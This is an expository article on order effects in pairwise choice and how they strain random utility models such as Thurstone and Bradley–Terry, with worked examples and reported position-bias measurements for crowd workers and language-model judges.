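# Order effects in pairwise choice and what they do to random utility models

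## What does a random utility model assume, and how does swapping two options test it?

A random utility model is a mathematical account of choices that vary. Each option has a utility, a number for how much the chooser values it, which varies randomly from one occasion to the next. The chooser takes whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. Psychologists, economists and statisticians fit these models to pairwise choices, in which a person must choose one of two options, to place all the options on a single scale of value. An order effect is a change in those choices when the two options swap places on a page, on a screen or in a spoken question. Order effects are a problem for random utility models because the models assign value only to the options themselves.

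*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober) gives an everyday example. A doctoral student meets his adviser three times a week, and each time he offers her a choice of two places on campus. Over 30 offers of each pair, she chooses the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. Her choices seem to run in a circle. But she teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, and she always picks the nearer place. On any given day she ranks the three places consistently, and the circle appears only when the days are combined.

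The probabilities in a random utility model can describe a group of people or a single person. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, note that economists who study demand usually mean the share of consumers who prefer one option to another, while psychologists usually mean how often one individual picks it. Ryan (2019), in *Stochastic EU*, distinguishes two reasons a single person's choices may vary. Their preferences may change, as the adviser's do, or their preferences may stay fixed while they make random mistakes in acting on them. Both can produce the same choice probability for any one pair.

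### Three models, each stricter than the last

The general random utility model assigns a probability to every possible strict ranking of the options. The chance of picking A over B is the total probability of the rankings that place A above B. The adviser has three rankings, each with probability one third, and the model allows the resulting circle. Voting theorists call this pattern the Condorcet paradox, in which three voters, each with a consistent ranking, can produce a majority for A over B, for B over C and for C over A.

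There is a limit to how strong the circle can be. Any single ranking satisfies at most two of the three statements "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A", so their probabilities cannot sum to more than 2:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

This is the triangle condition. The adviser's three probabilities of two thirds add up to 2, which is exactly the limit. Regenwetter and colleagues compare her with a second adviser who looks far more sensible. He picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices don't form a cycle, but his probabilities of picking A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which no mixture of rankings can produce. Given his first two percentages, he would have to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. So the general model allows some majority cycles and rules out some choice patterns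 that have none. Real violations of the condition seem to be rare. Regenwetter and colleagues found four statistically significant ones in 107 data sets that pooled many participants.

With up to five options, choice probabilities fit the general model exactly when every triple satisfies the triangle condition. With six options, the condition is no longer sufficient. In an example by He and Natenzon, every triple passes, but three events have probabilities that sum to more than 1, which the model rules out because no ranking can satisfy more than one of them.

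The common-link model is stricter. It gives each option a fixed utility u and turns the utility gap into a probability through a single curve F, the link function:

P(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B))

F rises with the utility gap and is symmetric, F(x) = 1 − F(−x), so two options of equal utility each have a 50% chance of being chosen. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews the two standard curves for F. The normal curve gives Thurstone's 1927 model, and the logistic curve gives the Bradley–Terry model. The paper's running example comes from 303 students in Vienna, who compared six universities, two at a time, as places for a term abroad. With Stockholm, the least popular, set at zero, the Thurstone estimates are 0.982 for London and 0.561 for Paris. The normal curve converts this gap of 0.421 into a 66% chance of picking London over Paris.

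The formula uses only the differences between utilities, so adding 10 to every utility changes no probability. As Cattelan points out, two people can therefore give identical answers even if one likes every option and the other dislikes them all. The zero point of the utility scale is a convention, and the unit comes from the amount of randomness in the choices.

The curve F describes that randomness. If every option has a fixed utility plus an independent random disturbance, drawn each time from the same distribution, then F is the distribution of the difference between two disturbances. Normal disturbances lead to Thurstone's model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) state in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that disturbances with a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell with a long right tail) lead to the logistic curve. Models built this way are special cases of the general random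 utility model. With six or more options, a symmetric curve chosen arbitrarily may not give a random utility model, because the triangle condition is no longer enough to guarantee one.

A common link F rules out majority cycles. If A has at least as much utility as B, and B at least as much as C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. Since F rises with the gap, the rate at which A is chosen over C must be at least the larger of the rates for A over B and B over C. This property is called strong stochastic transitivity. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires the rate for A over C to be at least the smaller of those two rates, and weak stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least one half.

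Strong stochastic transitivity often fails in experiments for a reason unrelated to order. He and Natenzon cite a study by Amos Tversky and Edward Russo in which prison inmates in Michigan picked the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. Inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rival of similar shape and 67% of the time against the rival of a different shape, although they split evenly between the two rivals. A common link would require the two rates to be equal. Female túngara frogs choosing between mating calls showed a comparable failure. They preferred call B to A in 63% of trials, A to C in 84%, and B to C in only 69%. He and Natenzon explain these failures by proposing that some pairs are harder to compare than others. They prove that moderate stochastic transitivity holds exactly when the choice probability is a function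 of the utility gap divided by a distance between the two options. Their model is less restrictive than a common link, but it still gives each pair one choice probability regardless of order.

The Bradley–Terry model also fixes the curve, by setting the log-odds of picking A over B equal to u(A) − u(B), where the odds are the chance of picking A divided by the chance of picking B. Ernst Zermelo devised the model for chess in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). Developers of language models now use it to learn a scoring function for answers from people's pairwise judgments. Its extra restriction is that odds multiply. If the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C, they must be 6 to 1 for A over C. Equivalently, the model obeys the product rule, under which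 the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" is exactly as probable as the reverse cycle.

To see how much the models differ in strictness, suppose a chooser picks A over B two thirds of the time and B over C three quarters of the time.

| Model | Permitted rate for A over C |
|---|---|
| General random utility | 42% to 100% |
| Common link, curve left open | above 75% |
| Thurstone | 86.5% |
| Bradley–Terry | 85.7% |

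The general model even allows C to be chosen over A most of the time. The normal and logistic curves give almost the same answer, consistent with Hamilton and colleagues' remark that the two fitted models are usually very similar.

### Swapping the options

All of these models share an assumption that their notation hides. He and Natenzon write ρ(i, j) for the chance of picking i over j and require that ρ(i, j) + ρ(j, i) = 1. Taken as bookkeeping, the equation means only that the chooser takes exactly one of the two options. But the options always come in some order, so the data are really about ordered pairs. Write P(A | AB) for the chance of picking A when A comes first, and P(A | BA) for the chance of picking A when B comes first. Swap symmetry is the claim that

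P(A | AB) = P(A | BA)

If ρ(i, j) instead stands for the chance that i wins when i comes first, then ρ(i, j) + ρ(j, i) = 1 is the same claim, that i is equally likely to win whether it comes first or second. Data can contradict this claim.

Suppose that a chooser faces the same two options many times in each order, with these results:

| Order | Picks A | Picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 80% | 20% |
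| B first | 50% | 50% |

The probability of choosing A falls by 30 percentage points when A moves from first place to second, and this difference is the swap asymmetry. None of the models above fits the table. Under general random utility, the probability of choosing A is the total probability of the rankings with A above B, which cannot be both 80% and 50%. Under Bradley–Terry, the top row implies a utility gap of about 1.39 (the logarithm of 4) and the bottom row a gap of zero. Changing the curve F does not help, because F has only one value at any given gap, and dividing the gap by a distance does not help either. This test needs only two options, whereas any test of transitivity needs at least three.

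The table refutes the assumption that utility depends only on the option, and that A therefore has the same distribution of values in both orders. The randomness itself is consistent with the table, since 80% and 50% are both valid choice probabilities.

This conclusion holds only if the order does not depend on the chooser's state. The adviser prefers the alumni centre to the library on Mondays and Fridays, and the library to the alumni centre on Wednesdays. If the student happens to name the preferred place first each day, the adviser will always choose the first place named and will seem to be influenced by order while ignoring it. Drawing the order at random for each offer removes the problem.

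### Reversals that chance produces

If you ask a question once in each order and the answer changes, that doesn't prove an order effect, because answers also change by chance. Suppose a chooser has no order effect and picks A with probability p on every trial, independently of the other trials. Two trials have different winners if A wins and then B, or B and then A. Each of these sequences has probability p(1 − p), so the reversal rate is 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when p is 0.5, 32% when p is 0.8, and 9.5% when p is 0.95.

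Frequent reversals don't necessarily indicate an order effect. The chooser in the table, asked once in each order, picks different winners 50% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 plus 0.2 × 0.5). A chooser with no order effect and a steady 65% preference for A does so 45.5% of the time. These rates are hard to tell apart, but the direction of the reversals easily distinguishes the two choosers. For the chooser in the table, the option shown first wins both times in 40% of paired trials, and the option shown second wins both times in 10%. Without an order effect, the two kinds of reversal are equally common, at about 23% each. The difference between the two rates always equals the swap asymmetry, here 30 points.

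Measuring that difference takes a fair amount of data. With 20 trials in each order, the standard error of the 30-point gap in the table is about 14 points, so the gap is only about two standard errors from zero. In his 1969 experiment on circular preferences, Tversky presented each pair 20 times in total and put other questions in between so that participants would not simply recall their earlier answers. The formula 2p(1 − p) depends on answers being independent in this way, since someone who remembers the last answer and repeats it will reverse less often. A single reversal is decisive only if the chooser's answers never vary when the order stays the same, because the baseline is then zero.

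### One utility per position

A defender of random utility can restore the fit by treating "A in first place" and "A in second place" as different options. Let s(A) be the utility of A in first place and t(A) its utility in second place, and likewise for B. Then

P(A | AB) = F(s(A) − t(B)) and P(A | BA) = F(t(A) − s(B))

The model now fits the table. With the logistic curve, s(A) − t(B) is 1.39 and t(A) − s(B) is zero. Sports statisticians routinely use a restricted form of this device to represent home advantage. Cattelan describes it as an additional term in the formula, and Fang and colleagues treat it as one case of a wider family in which utility depends on features of the occasion. In sport the extra term represents something real, because a team may well play better at home, but the library is no closer to the adviser's classroom when the student names it first.

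The device makes the model rule out less. With two options, the enlarged model fits any pair of probabilities, so no result could count against it. With three options, there are six ordered pairs and five free numbers (six utilities less the arbitrary zero), which leaves a single restriction. The general random utility model is weakened even more. For three options, a condition on a cycle of six comparisons replaces its triangle condition, and the six probabilities may sum to as much as 5. The average probability around the cycle can therefore reach five sixths, up from two thirds under the triangle condition.

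Having two scales of value also makes the chooser's preferences harder to interpret, because A may be above B on the first-place scale and below B on the second-place scale. No choice directly compares A and B on the same scale, because they cannot both be first or both be second. If first place adds the same constant to the log-odds of every option, the two scales differ only by a constant, and the gap between A and B can be recovered even from the 80/50 table. But this is an additional assumption about the chooser, and two options alone cannot test it.

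### Position as a frame

Position and wording are both frames, features of the presentation that should not affect the choice. Exactly one option in each pair comes first, so whatever an option gains by being first, the other loses. If coming first adds a constant b to an option's log-odds of being picked, and A's utility minus B's is g, then the log-odds of picking A are g + b when A comes first and g − b when B does. By contrast, two wordings, such as "Which would you keep?" and "Which would you give up?", might both favour A, so there is no reason to expect their effects to offset each other.

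Pairwise choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the two options' utilities. A bonus for first place and an equal penalty for second place therefore produce the same probabilities, and we cannot tell them apart from choices alone. A feature of the presentation that raised both utilities equally would not change the probabilities. Presenting every pair equally often in both orders gives each option an equal share of first place, but the two advantages cancel on the log-odds scale only if first place is worth as much to A as to B.

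## How large are order effects in human and language-model judgments?

Market researchers were writing about order effects by 1969, when R. L. Day published *Position bias in paired product tests*. In a paired product test, a consumer tries two products, often one after the other, and says which is better. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) cites Day's paper as evidence that people tend to choose the left or first option, but it repeats none of Day's figures, so the citation doesn't give the size of the effect.

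### Crowd workers and voters

Bugakova and colleagues at Yandex looked for the same tendency in crowdsourced work, in which many people do short paid tasks online. One of their data sets contains 490 passages of text. In each task, a worker read two passages, A and B, and said which was harder to understand, or that they couldn't decide. The 624 workers made 13,856 comparisons in 1,424 tasks, an average of nearly ten per task, and no worker made more than 40.

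Bugakova and colleagues inferred the bias from a model called factorBT, rather than reporting how often a passage won in each position. The model assumes that each worker has their own probability of answering according to the Bradley–Terry model, and otherwise answers based only on irrelevant features of the task, such as which passage is on the left. Where the passages' difficulty levels were known, factorBT ranked them more accurately than the rival models did, and the team concluded that the workers' answers contain position bias.

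That inference is reasonable but indirect. CrowdBT, one of the competing methods, already gives less weight to workers who answer at random, so carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. But the improvement is in ranking accuracy, which doesn't measure how many percentage points a passage gains from being on the left. The analysis also doesn't compare the same worker's answers to the same pair in both orders, which would separate an order effect from ordinary randomness.

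The paper's most striking results come from adding simulated workers who always choose passage A. When there were as many of these as real workers, only factorBT kept its accuracy. This tests how well the model works under a known bias and doesn't measure how biased people are.

In a second experiment, Bugakova and colleagues asked 194 workers, recruited through Yandex's own platform, to choose between Google's first page of results and Yandex's fifth page for the same queries. Some workers could recognise the Yandex page by its design, and the researchers report a bias towards Yandex as well as the position bias. If one company's page had appeared on the left more often, a count of left-hand wins would have mixed the two biases.

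People also vote on the responses of AI systems, most prominently on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tallies 5,430 decisive votes from this site, 2,771 for response "a" and 2,659 for response "b". The tally does not show which letter was on which side. If "a" was always the first response, the first response won 51.0% of the votes. If the site also assigned positions at random, the average swap asymmetry would be 2.1 points, with a standard error of 1.4 points, so it could easily be zero. The same calculation would not work for the human labels from PandaLM, another benchmark in the paper, because its original display order was one-sided, and a model that always comes first may win because of its position or because of its answers.

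Cai and colleagues fit a position effect for every language model in their study but none for the human voters. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also omit a position effect when they build their human reference ranking from 1,689 votes. Both teams therefore use human votes as a standard for language models without estimating the effect of order on those votes.

### Three measures for language-model judges

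Researchers give a language-model judge a question and two responses and ask it to pick the better one. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama series on 22 tasks, with over 150,000 evaluations. On the 80 questions of the MT-Bench benchmark, each judge compared the answers of 30 models with those of a fixed opponent, Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a set of software-development tasks, each judge compared ten models with human solutions. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, for 2,400 swapped pairs on MT-Bench and 1,120 on DevBench.

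**Repetition stability** measures how often a judge gives the same answer to the same prompt, with the options in the same order. Shi and colleagues sent each prompt in a sample three times, calculated the share of trials that produced the most common answer, and averaged that share over prompts. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 1 so that repeated answers could differ.

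A judge that tosses a coin has an average repetition stability of 75%, because at least two of the three trials always agree when there are only two possible answers. A judge that gives one answer with probability p, independently on each trial, has an expected score of 1 − p(1 − p). The reversal rate between two such trials is 2p(1 − p), which is twice the shortfall from a perfect score. A repetition stability of 95% therefore means that about 10% of verdicts would change on a second trial, even if the order of the options stayed the same.

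**Position consistency** is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same response in both orders. The remaining pairs are reversals, and some of them would have happened by chance. To see how many, let p be the probability of picking A when A comes first, and q the probability when A comes second:

- Two trials in opposite orders disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).
- Two trials in the same order disagree with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), averaged over the two orders.

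The difference between these rates is (p − q)², the square of the swap asymmetry. The chooser who picks A 80% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second changes its verdict on 50% of swaps and 41% of plain repeats. A swap asymmetry of 30 points therefore adds only 9 points to the reversal rate, and an asymmetry of 10 points would add 1 point. Position consistency is thus insensitive to moderate order effects, and most of the inconsistency it measures may be randomness.

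Shi and colleagues require high repetition stability before interpreting their other measures, and they conclude that random variation cannot explain the position bias of capable judges. This is good evidence that order effects exist, but because the study does not subtract chance reversals, its consistency rates still combine order effects with chance.

**Preference fairness** measures the direction of the bias. Among the reversed pairs, let f be the number in which the judge picked the first response both times, and s the number in which it picked the second both times. Shi and colleagues define a raw score as

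s × s/(f + s) − f × f/(f + s)

and rescale it to run from −1, when the judge always picks the first response, to +1, when it always picks the second. They present the formula as an improvement on simple counts. But when the judge has only two options, it reduces to s − f. With n pairs, the most extreme possible values are −n and n, so the rescaled score is (s − f)/n. This is the average swap asymmetry with its sign reversed, and the 80/50 chooser would score −0.30.

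Chance reversals do not push preference fairness away from zero. But a score near zero for a whole benchmark doesn't show that order has no effect on the judge, because real order effects on different tasks can cancel. A judge that leans 30 points towards the first response on one task and 30 points towards the second on another has an overall score of zero. Shi and colleagues found that the direction of the preference was highly volatile, even for the same judge on different tasks.

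### How far judges differ

Cai and colleagues collected a larger set of swapped judgments. They took 7,738 records from Chatbot Arena, 1,199 from MT-Bench and 945 from PandaLM, each with a prompt, two responses and a human label, and had 22 language models judge every pair of responses in both orders. They dropped one model, StableLM 2, because it declared a tie more than half the time on every benchmark. The remaining 18 open-weight models and three commercial ones produced about 410,000 judgments.

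Each judge saw a record only once in each order, so Cai and colleagues pool the records to separate order effects from chance. For each judge, they estimate a score for every model compared and one additive order effect, b. They can separate b from the scores because the judge saw each record in both orders. Chance reversals make the estimate of b less certain but don't bias it toward either order.

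The estimated effects vary considerably in size and sign across the 21 judges, and judges with larger effects generally reversed more often. The five that reversed most on Chatbot Arena were Mistral-Small 3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B with reasoning turned off, GLM4-9B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. This group includes a commercial model and models of very different sizes, so larger judges can be sensitive to order too.

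Cai and colleagues excluded ties, which made up about 7% of judgments on Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench and 11% on PandaLM, from the main analysis. They note that ties can carry information about position. If a judge picks the first response in one order and declares a tie in the other, the order has affected its judgment without reversing it. Counting each tie as half a win did not change their qualitative conclusions.

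Liu and colleagues reanalysed another data set, In-House, and estimated the order effect for each judge. In this data set, 18 language models judged the responses of 45 candidate models to 990 questions. In 7,114 groups of about three judgments each, the same judge saw the same two texts in both orders, so differences in quality between the responses cannot be mistaken for an order effect.

For each judge, they used the groups from 594 of the questions to estimate the swap asymmetry between two equally good responses. The estimates below are in percentage points, and positive numbers mean the judge favored the first response.

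| Swap asymmetry between equal responses | Judges |
|---|---|
| +90 to +94 | GLM-4.5-Air, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Mixtral-8x7B |
| +48 to +79 | gemma-3n-E4B, Llama-3.3-70B |
| +21 to +36 | Qwen3-Next-80B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-235B, moonshot-v1-128k, gpt-oss-20b |
| +12 to +18 | gpt-oss-120b, Llama-4-Maverick, moonshot-v1-32k, kimi-k2-0905, kimi-k2-thinking-turbo |
| −6 | deepseek-chat |
| −71 to −41 | cogito-v2-preview-llama-109B, Llama-4-Scout |

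Fifteen of the 18 judges favour the first response and three favour the second. The median asymmetry is 23 points towards the first response, and a judge with that asymmetry picks the first of two equally good responses about 62% of the time. Ignoring direction, the median asymmetry is 31 points. Five judges have an asymmetry above 70 points, so position largely decides their close comparisons.

The most extreme case in the matched swaps is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which picked the first response in over 99% of its judgments. Its entry in the table is lower, at 94 points, because Liu and colleagues added a statistical penalty to keep the estimate of b finite. Without the penalty, the estimate would be infinite for a judge that picks the same position every time. The same applies to GLM-4.5-Air. For these two judges, the table shows that the effect is very large, but not its exact size.

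Related models can have very different position biases. Llama-4-Maverick leans 15 points towards the first response and Llama-4-Scout 71 points towards the second, while the two Kimi K2 judges both lean 12 points towards the first. Shi and colleagues found that a judge's model series helped to predict its position bias in their regressions. In the In-House data, however, the series would have predicted Scout's bias poorly, so each model used as a judge needs to be tested individually.

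Liu and colleagues also tested how much position helps predict new verdicts. They fitted a model with candidate scores and a separate sensitivity to quality for each judge, then added one position effect per judge. On held-out prompts, this addition reduced prediction error, measured by log loss, by between 14% and 23% across In-House, UltraFeedback, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. On In-House, log loss fell from 0.623 to 0.482, compared with 0.693 for always predicting 50%. Random variation in the original verdicts could not produce this improvement, because it would not recur on new prompts. Adding response length, or whether a response came from the judge's own model family, helped much less on every data set.

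### Why consistency rates are not comparable across data sets

A judge's position consistency depends on both its order effect and the difference in utility between the responses. The table compares a judge with no order effect to one for which coming first raises a response's log-odds of being picked by b = 1.

| Utility gap | Consistency, b = 0 | Consistency, b = 1 | Swap asymmetry, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
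| 0 | 50% | 39% | 46 points |
| 1 | 61% | 50% | 38 points |
| 2 | 79% | 71% | 22 points |
| 3 | 91% | 87% | 10 points |
| 4 | 96% | 95% | 4 points |

The second judge has the same b in every row, yet its consistency rises from 39% to 95% as the gap grows. It scores 87% on a data set where every gap is 3, while a judge with no order effect scores only 61% on one where every gap is 1. Ranking the two judges by these percentages would therefore place the biased judge higher.

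A large gap raises consistency by making chance reversals rarer and by pushing both order-specific probabilities close to 100%, where a shift in the log-odds changes them very little. Chance reversals don't affect the swap asymmetry, but it still shrinks when both probabilities are near 100%, which is why it falls from 46 points to 4 in the table. Preference fairness has the same limitation because it is an average of swap asymmetries.

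The choice of opponents can therefore change a benchmark's consistency rate even if the judge stays the same. On MT-Bench, Shi and colleagues compared every model with Vicuna-13B. A stronger fixed opponent would have narrowed the quality gap for the best candidates, lowering their consistency rates, and widened it for the weakest, raising theirs.

Their own results agree with this account. They report that the quality gap between two solutions strongly affects position bias, while prompt length matters very little. But part of this relationship comes from how they measure quality. They calculate the gap from the same judge's verdicts, as the distance between a candidate's win rate and 50%, and they count each reversal as half a win for both sides. A judge that always picks the first response therefore gives every candidate a win rate of 50% and a quality gap of zero, however different the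 answers are. With two options, the measured gap can never exceed half the consistency rate. A quality score that doesn't depend on the judge's verdicts, such as human ratings, would make a better test.

The same problem affects comparisons between judges on a single data set, because utility gaps are measured in units of each judge's own randomness. A judge that distinguishes sharply between good and bad responses has larger gaps on the same texts. In the In-House data, the estimated swap asymmetry between equally good responses is 36 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 25 for moonshot-v1-128k, so moonshot's order effect is about two thirds the size of Qwen's. Across all verdicts, whatever the quality gap, first-place wins exceed second-place wins by 33 points for Qwen and only 12 for moonshot, which makes moonshot's effect look about one third the size. The pooled figures include pairs that did not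 appear in both orders, so the mix of responses in first place may account for some of the difference. But moonshot also responds much more strongly to quality in Liu and colleagues' estimates, so position is less likely to change its verdict.

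## What can be recovered when position adds a constant advantage?

If appearing first helps every option equally, a researcher who knows the link function can work out both the utility gaps and the size of the order effect. The usual model for this case is Davidson and Beaver's 1977 extension of Bradley–Terry. Cai and colleagues fitted a version of it to each of their 21 language-model judges.

### One model, two ways of writing it

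Statisticians often write the Bradley–Terry model in terms of worths. An option's worth, π, is a positive number whose logarithm is the option's utility, and the chance of picking A over B is π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). In the Davidson–Beaver model, first place multiplies an option's worth by a factor γ. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give the probability of picking A when A comes first as

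P(A | AB) = γπ(A) / (γπ(A) + π(B))

The factor γ is the same for every option. It is above 1 if coming first helps an option and below 1 if coming first hurts it. When B comes first, γ multiplies π(B) instead.

The second form is the additive order effect, where b = log γ. The log-odds of picking A are u(A) − u(B) + b when A comes first and u(A) − u(B) − b when B does.

This model fits the chooser who picks A 80% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. Let A have a worth of 2, B a worth of 1, and let γ be 2. When A comes first, its worth doubles to 4 while B's stays at 1, so the chooser picks A 80% of the time. When B comes first, its worth doubles to 2, which equals A's, so the chooser picks A half the time.

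Authors who work with worths call the order effect multiplicative, while those who work with log-odds call the same effect additive, which is confusing. Under either name, the number of percentage points that first place adds depends on the rival's relative strength. With γ = 2, first place raises an option's chance of being chosen from 50% to 66.7% against an equal rival, but only from 90% to 94.7% against a much weaker one.

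Beaver had earlier published a different model, with Gokhale in 1975, that does work on the probability. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Paired comparison model*, it has the form

P(A | AB) = (π(A) + δ) / (π(A) + π(B))

where each pair of options has its own δ. (The encyclopedia's matching formula for the second option has π(A) in the numerator where it needs π(B), since the two probabilities must sum to 1.) Because δ is in the numerator only, first place adds δ / (π(A) + π(B)) to the option's probability. Second place subtracts the same amount, so the mean of the two probabilities is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability without any order effect.

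For the 80/50 chooser, that mean is 65%, which implies a utility gap of 0.62. The Davidson–Beaver model gives a gap of 0.69 from the same two numbers. Both models fit the table perfectly, so choosing between them requires data from other pairs or a theoretical reason. The 1975 model has a theoretical drawback: δ cannot be larger than the smaller of the two worths, or some probability would exceed 100%. It therefore allows only a small effect when a pair is lopsided, while b in the Davidson–Beaver model can take any value.

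### Solving for the gap and the order effect

In the log-odds form, the order effect enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Adding A's two log-odds cancels b, and subtracting them cancels the utilities:

- utility gap = half the sum of A's log-odds in the two orders
- b = half the difference, A first minus A second

For the 80/50 chooser, A's log-odds are 1.39 when it comes first and zero when it comes second. The gap is the average of the two, 0.69, and b is half their difference, also 0.69. Converting the gap into a probability gives 66.7%, the rate at which the chooser would pick A if position had no effect. The geometric mean of the odds, 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, gives the same answer, since the square root of 4 × 1 is 2, or odds of 2 to 1.

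No one could observe this 66.7% in the experiment, because one of the options always comes first. It describes the options' relative value. Cai and colleagues distinguish it from the order-averaged probability, here 65%, which is the rate to expect when a coin toss decides the order. This average is always closer to 50%, for reasons covered in the discussion of apparent noise.

The estimates are imprecise when there are few trials. With n trials in each order, an observed log-odds has a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)). For the 80/50 chooser with 20 trials in each order, the standard error is about 0.36 for both the gap and b, which is about half the size of the estimates. With 100 trials in each order, it falls to 0.16.

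With more than two options, statistical software estimates all the utilities and b together by maximum likelihood. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) describes the usual method of including the order effect as an intercept, a constant added to every comparison's log-odds. Butler and Whelan explain that the fitted values must make the expected number of wins equal the actual number, both for each option and for first place. This is why the gap and b came out equal above. In 100 trials of each order, A would win 130 times out of 200, and so would whichever option came first.

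The method works for any symmetric link function if the log-odds are replaced with the inverse of that function. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) notes that Harris extended Thurstone's model to allow for order effects in 1957, twenty years before Davidson and Beaver's paper. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to the BradleyTerry2 software package, covers the logistic and normal curves and a third based on the Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails. The table applies all three curves to the 80/50 chooser and to a second chooser, who picks A 99% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second.

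| Curve | Position-free rate, 80/50 chooser | Position-free rate, 99/40 chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 66.3% | 85.0% |
| Logistic | 66.7% | 89.0% |
| Cauchy | 69.2% | 98.0% |

The assumed curve hardly affects the estimate for the first chooser but strongly affects it for the second, because the curves differ most in how large a gap they assign to a rate of 99%. A study with strong order effects or very unequal options will produce many rates this extreme, so its estimated gaps will depend more on the assumed curve.

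### Which comparisons identify the order effect?

Showing every pair in both orders doubles the number of trials, so researchers often want to know whether they can manage with less. Cai and colleagues give an exact condition. It concerns which ordered pairs the chooser sees, and it assumes that the log-odds model is right. In plain terms:

1. For every comparison, write down the log-odds that the first option wins. The model says these equal u(first) − u(second) + b.
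2. Choose a closed route through the options, moving from one to the next only where the chooser compared them, and ending at the starting point.
3. Add the log-odds for every step that goes from a first option to a second. Subtract them for every step that goes from a second option to a first.
4. The utilities cancel, because the route enters each option as often as it leaves it. The total is b multiplied by the number of forward steps minus the number of backward steps.

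If a closed route has unequal numbers of forward and backward steps, dividing the total around the route by the difference between those numbers gives b. If the numbers are equal on every closed route, more data from the same comparisons will not determine b. Recovering the utilities also requires a connected network of comparisons, since two groups of options that are never compared with each other have no common scale.

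Proposition 1 of Cai and colleagues states this formally, using a matrix with one row for each combination of pair and order. Each row has a 1 for one option, a −1 for its rival, and a final entry of 1 or −1 to record which came first. With N options and utilities centred on zero, the data identify every utility and the position advantage b exactly when this matrix has rank N. Equivalently, the network is connected and no linear combination of the option columns equals the order column.

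When the condition fails in a connected network, a researcher can give each option a level such that the first option in every comparison is exactly one level above the second. Adding any amount c to b, and subtracting c times each option's level from its utility, then leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A common example is a product test in which new products always come before old ones. Each new product is one level above each old product, so a general preference for the new products would look the same as a preference for first place.

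Showing even one pair in both orders avoids this problem. The route from A to B and back uses two comparisons, each in the forward direction, so the log-odds of the first option winning add up to 2b. For the 80/50 chooser, they are 1.39 and zero, so b is again 0.69. If b really is constant, one swapped pair is enough in principle to estimate it, and the other pairs need to appear in only one order. Swapping every pair makes the estimate more precise and makes it possible to check whether b is constant.

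A design with no swapped pairs can also satisfy the condition. A closed route with an odd number of steps cannot have equal numbers of forward and backward steps, so comparing three options in all three pairs always identifies b, whichever order each pair appears in. Suppose A comes first against both B and C, and B comes first against C. Then b equals the log-odds for A over B, plus those for B over C, minus those for A over C. If A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 88.9% of the time, b is 0.69.

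But this estimate depends entirely on the Bradley–Terry product rule. Three probabilities determine two utility gaps and b, so the model fits any data perfectly, and any failure of the product rule appears as an order effect. For example, if a chooser with no order effect follows Thurstone's normal curve, and picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, they will pick A over C 95.4% of the time. The formula then gives b = −0.26, a spurious advantage for second place of about 13 percentage points between two equal options. If each pair had appeared in both orders, the estimate would have been zero, because the order would not have changed how often A was chosen.

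Suppose the adviser always picks the nearer place, and the student always names the alumni centre before the library, the library before the coffee shop and the coffee shop before the alumni centre. The adviser then picks the first place named two thirds of the time in every pair, so the log-odds of picking it are 0.69 in all three pairs. Fitting the model would give b = 0.69 and exactly equal utilities for the three places, although order has no influence on him.

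An error in b distorts the utilities less when the network is large and the order is random. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, asked a language model to compare job applicants' cover letters two at a time and say which was stronger on each feature it mentioned. They randomised which letter came first and used a single position constant for all features. Giving each feature its own constant barely changed the letters' scores. Random order helps because each letter comes first in about half of its comparisons, so a mistaken b raises its estimated score in some and lowers it in others.

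### A baseline that always comes first

The simplest case in which the condition fails is when a researcher compares every candidate with the same baseline and always shows the baseline first. The only closed routes then go out and back along the same comparison, with one forward and one backward step. In every comparison, the log-odds that the baseline wins are its utility plus b, minus the candidate's utility, so the baseline's utility and b appear only as a sum.

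Suppose the baseline beats candidate X 80% of the time and candidate Y 60% of the time. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so Y ranks above X, with a utility 0.98 higher, whatever b is. Whether Y is better than the baseline is unknown, because that depends on b. If b is zero, the chooser prefers the baseline to Y. If b is 1, the baseline would beat Y only 36% of the time without the position advantage, so Y is the better option. This matters whenever the baseline is a product already on sale or a model already in use and the test is meant to decide whether to replace it.

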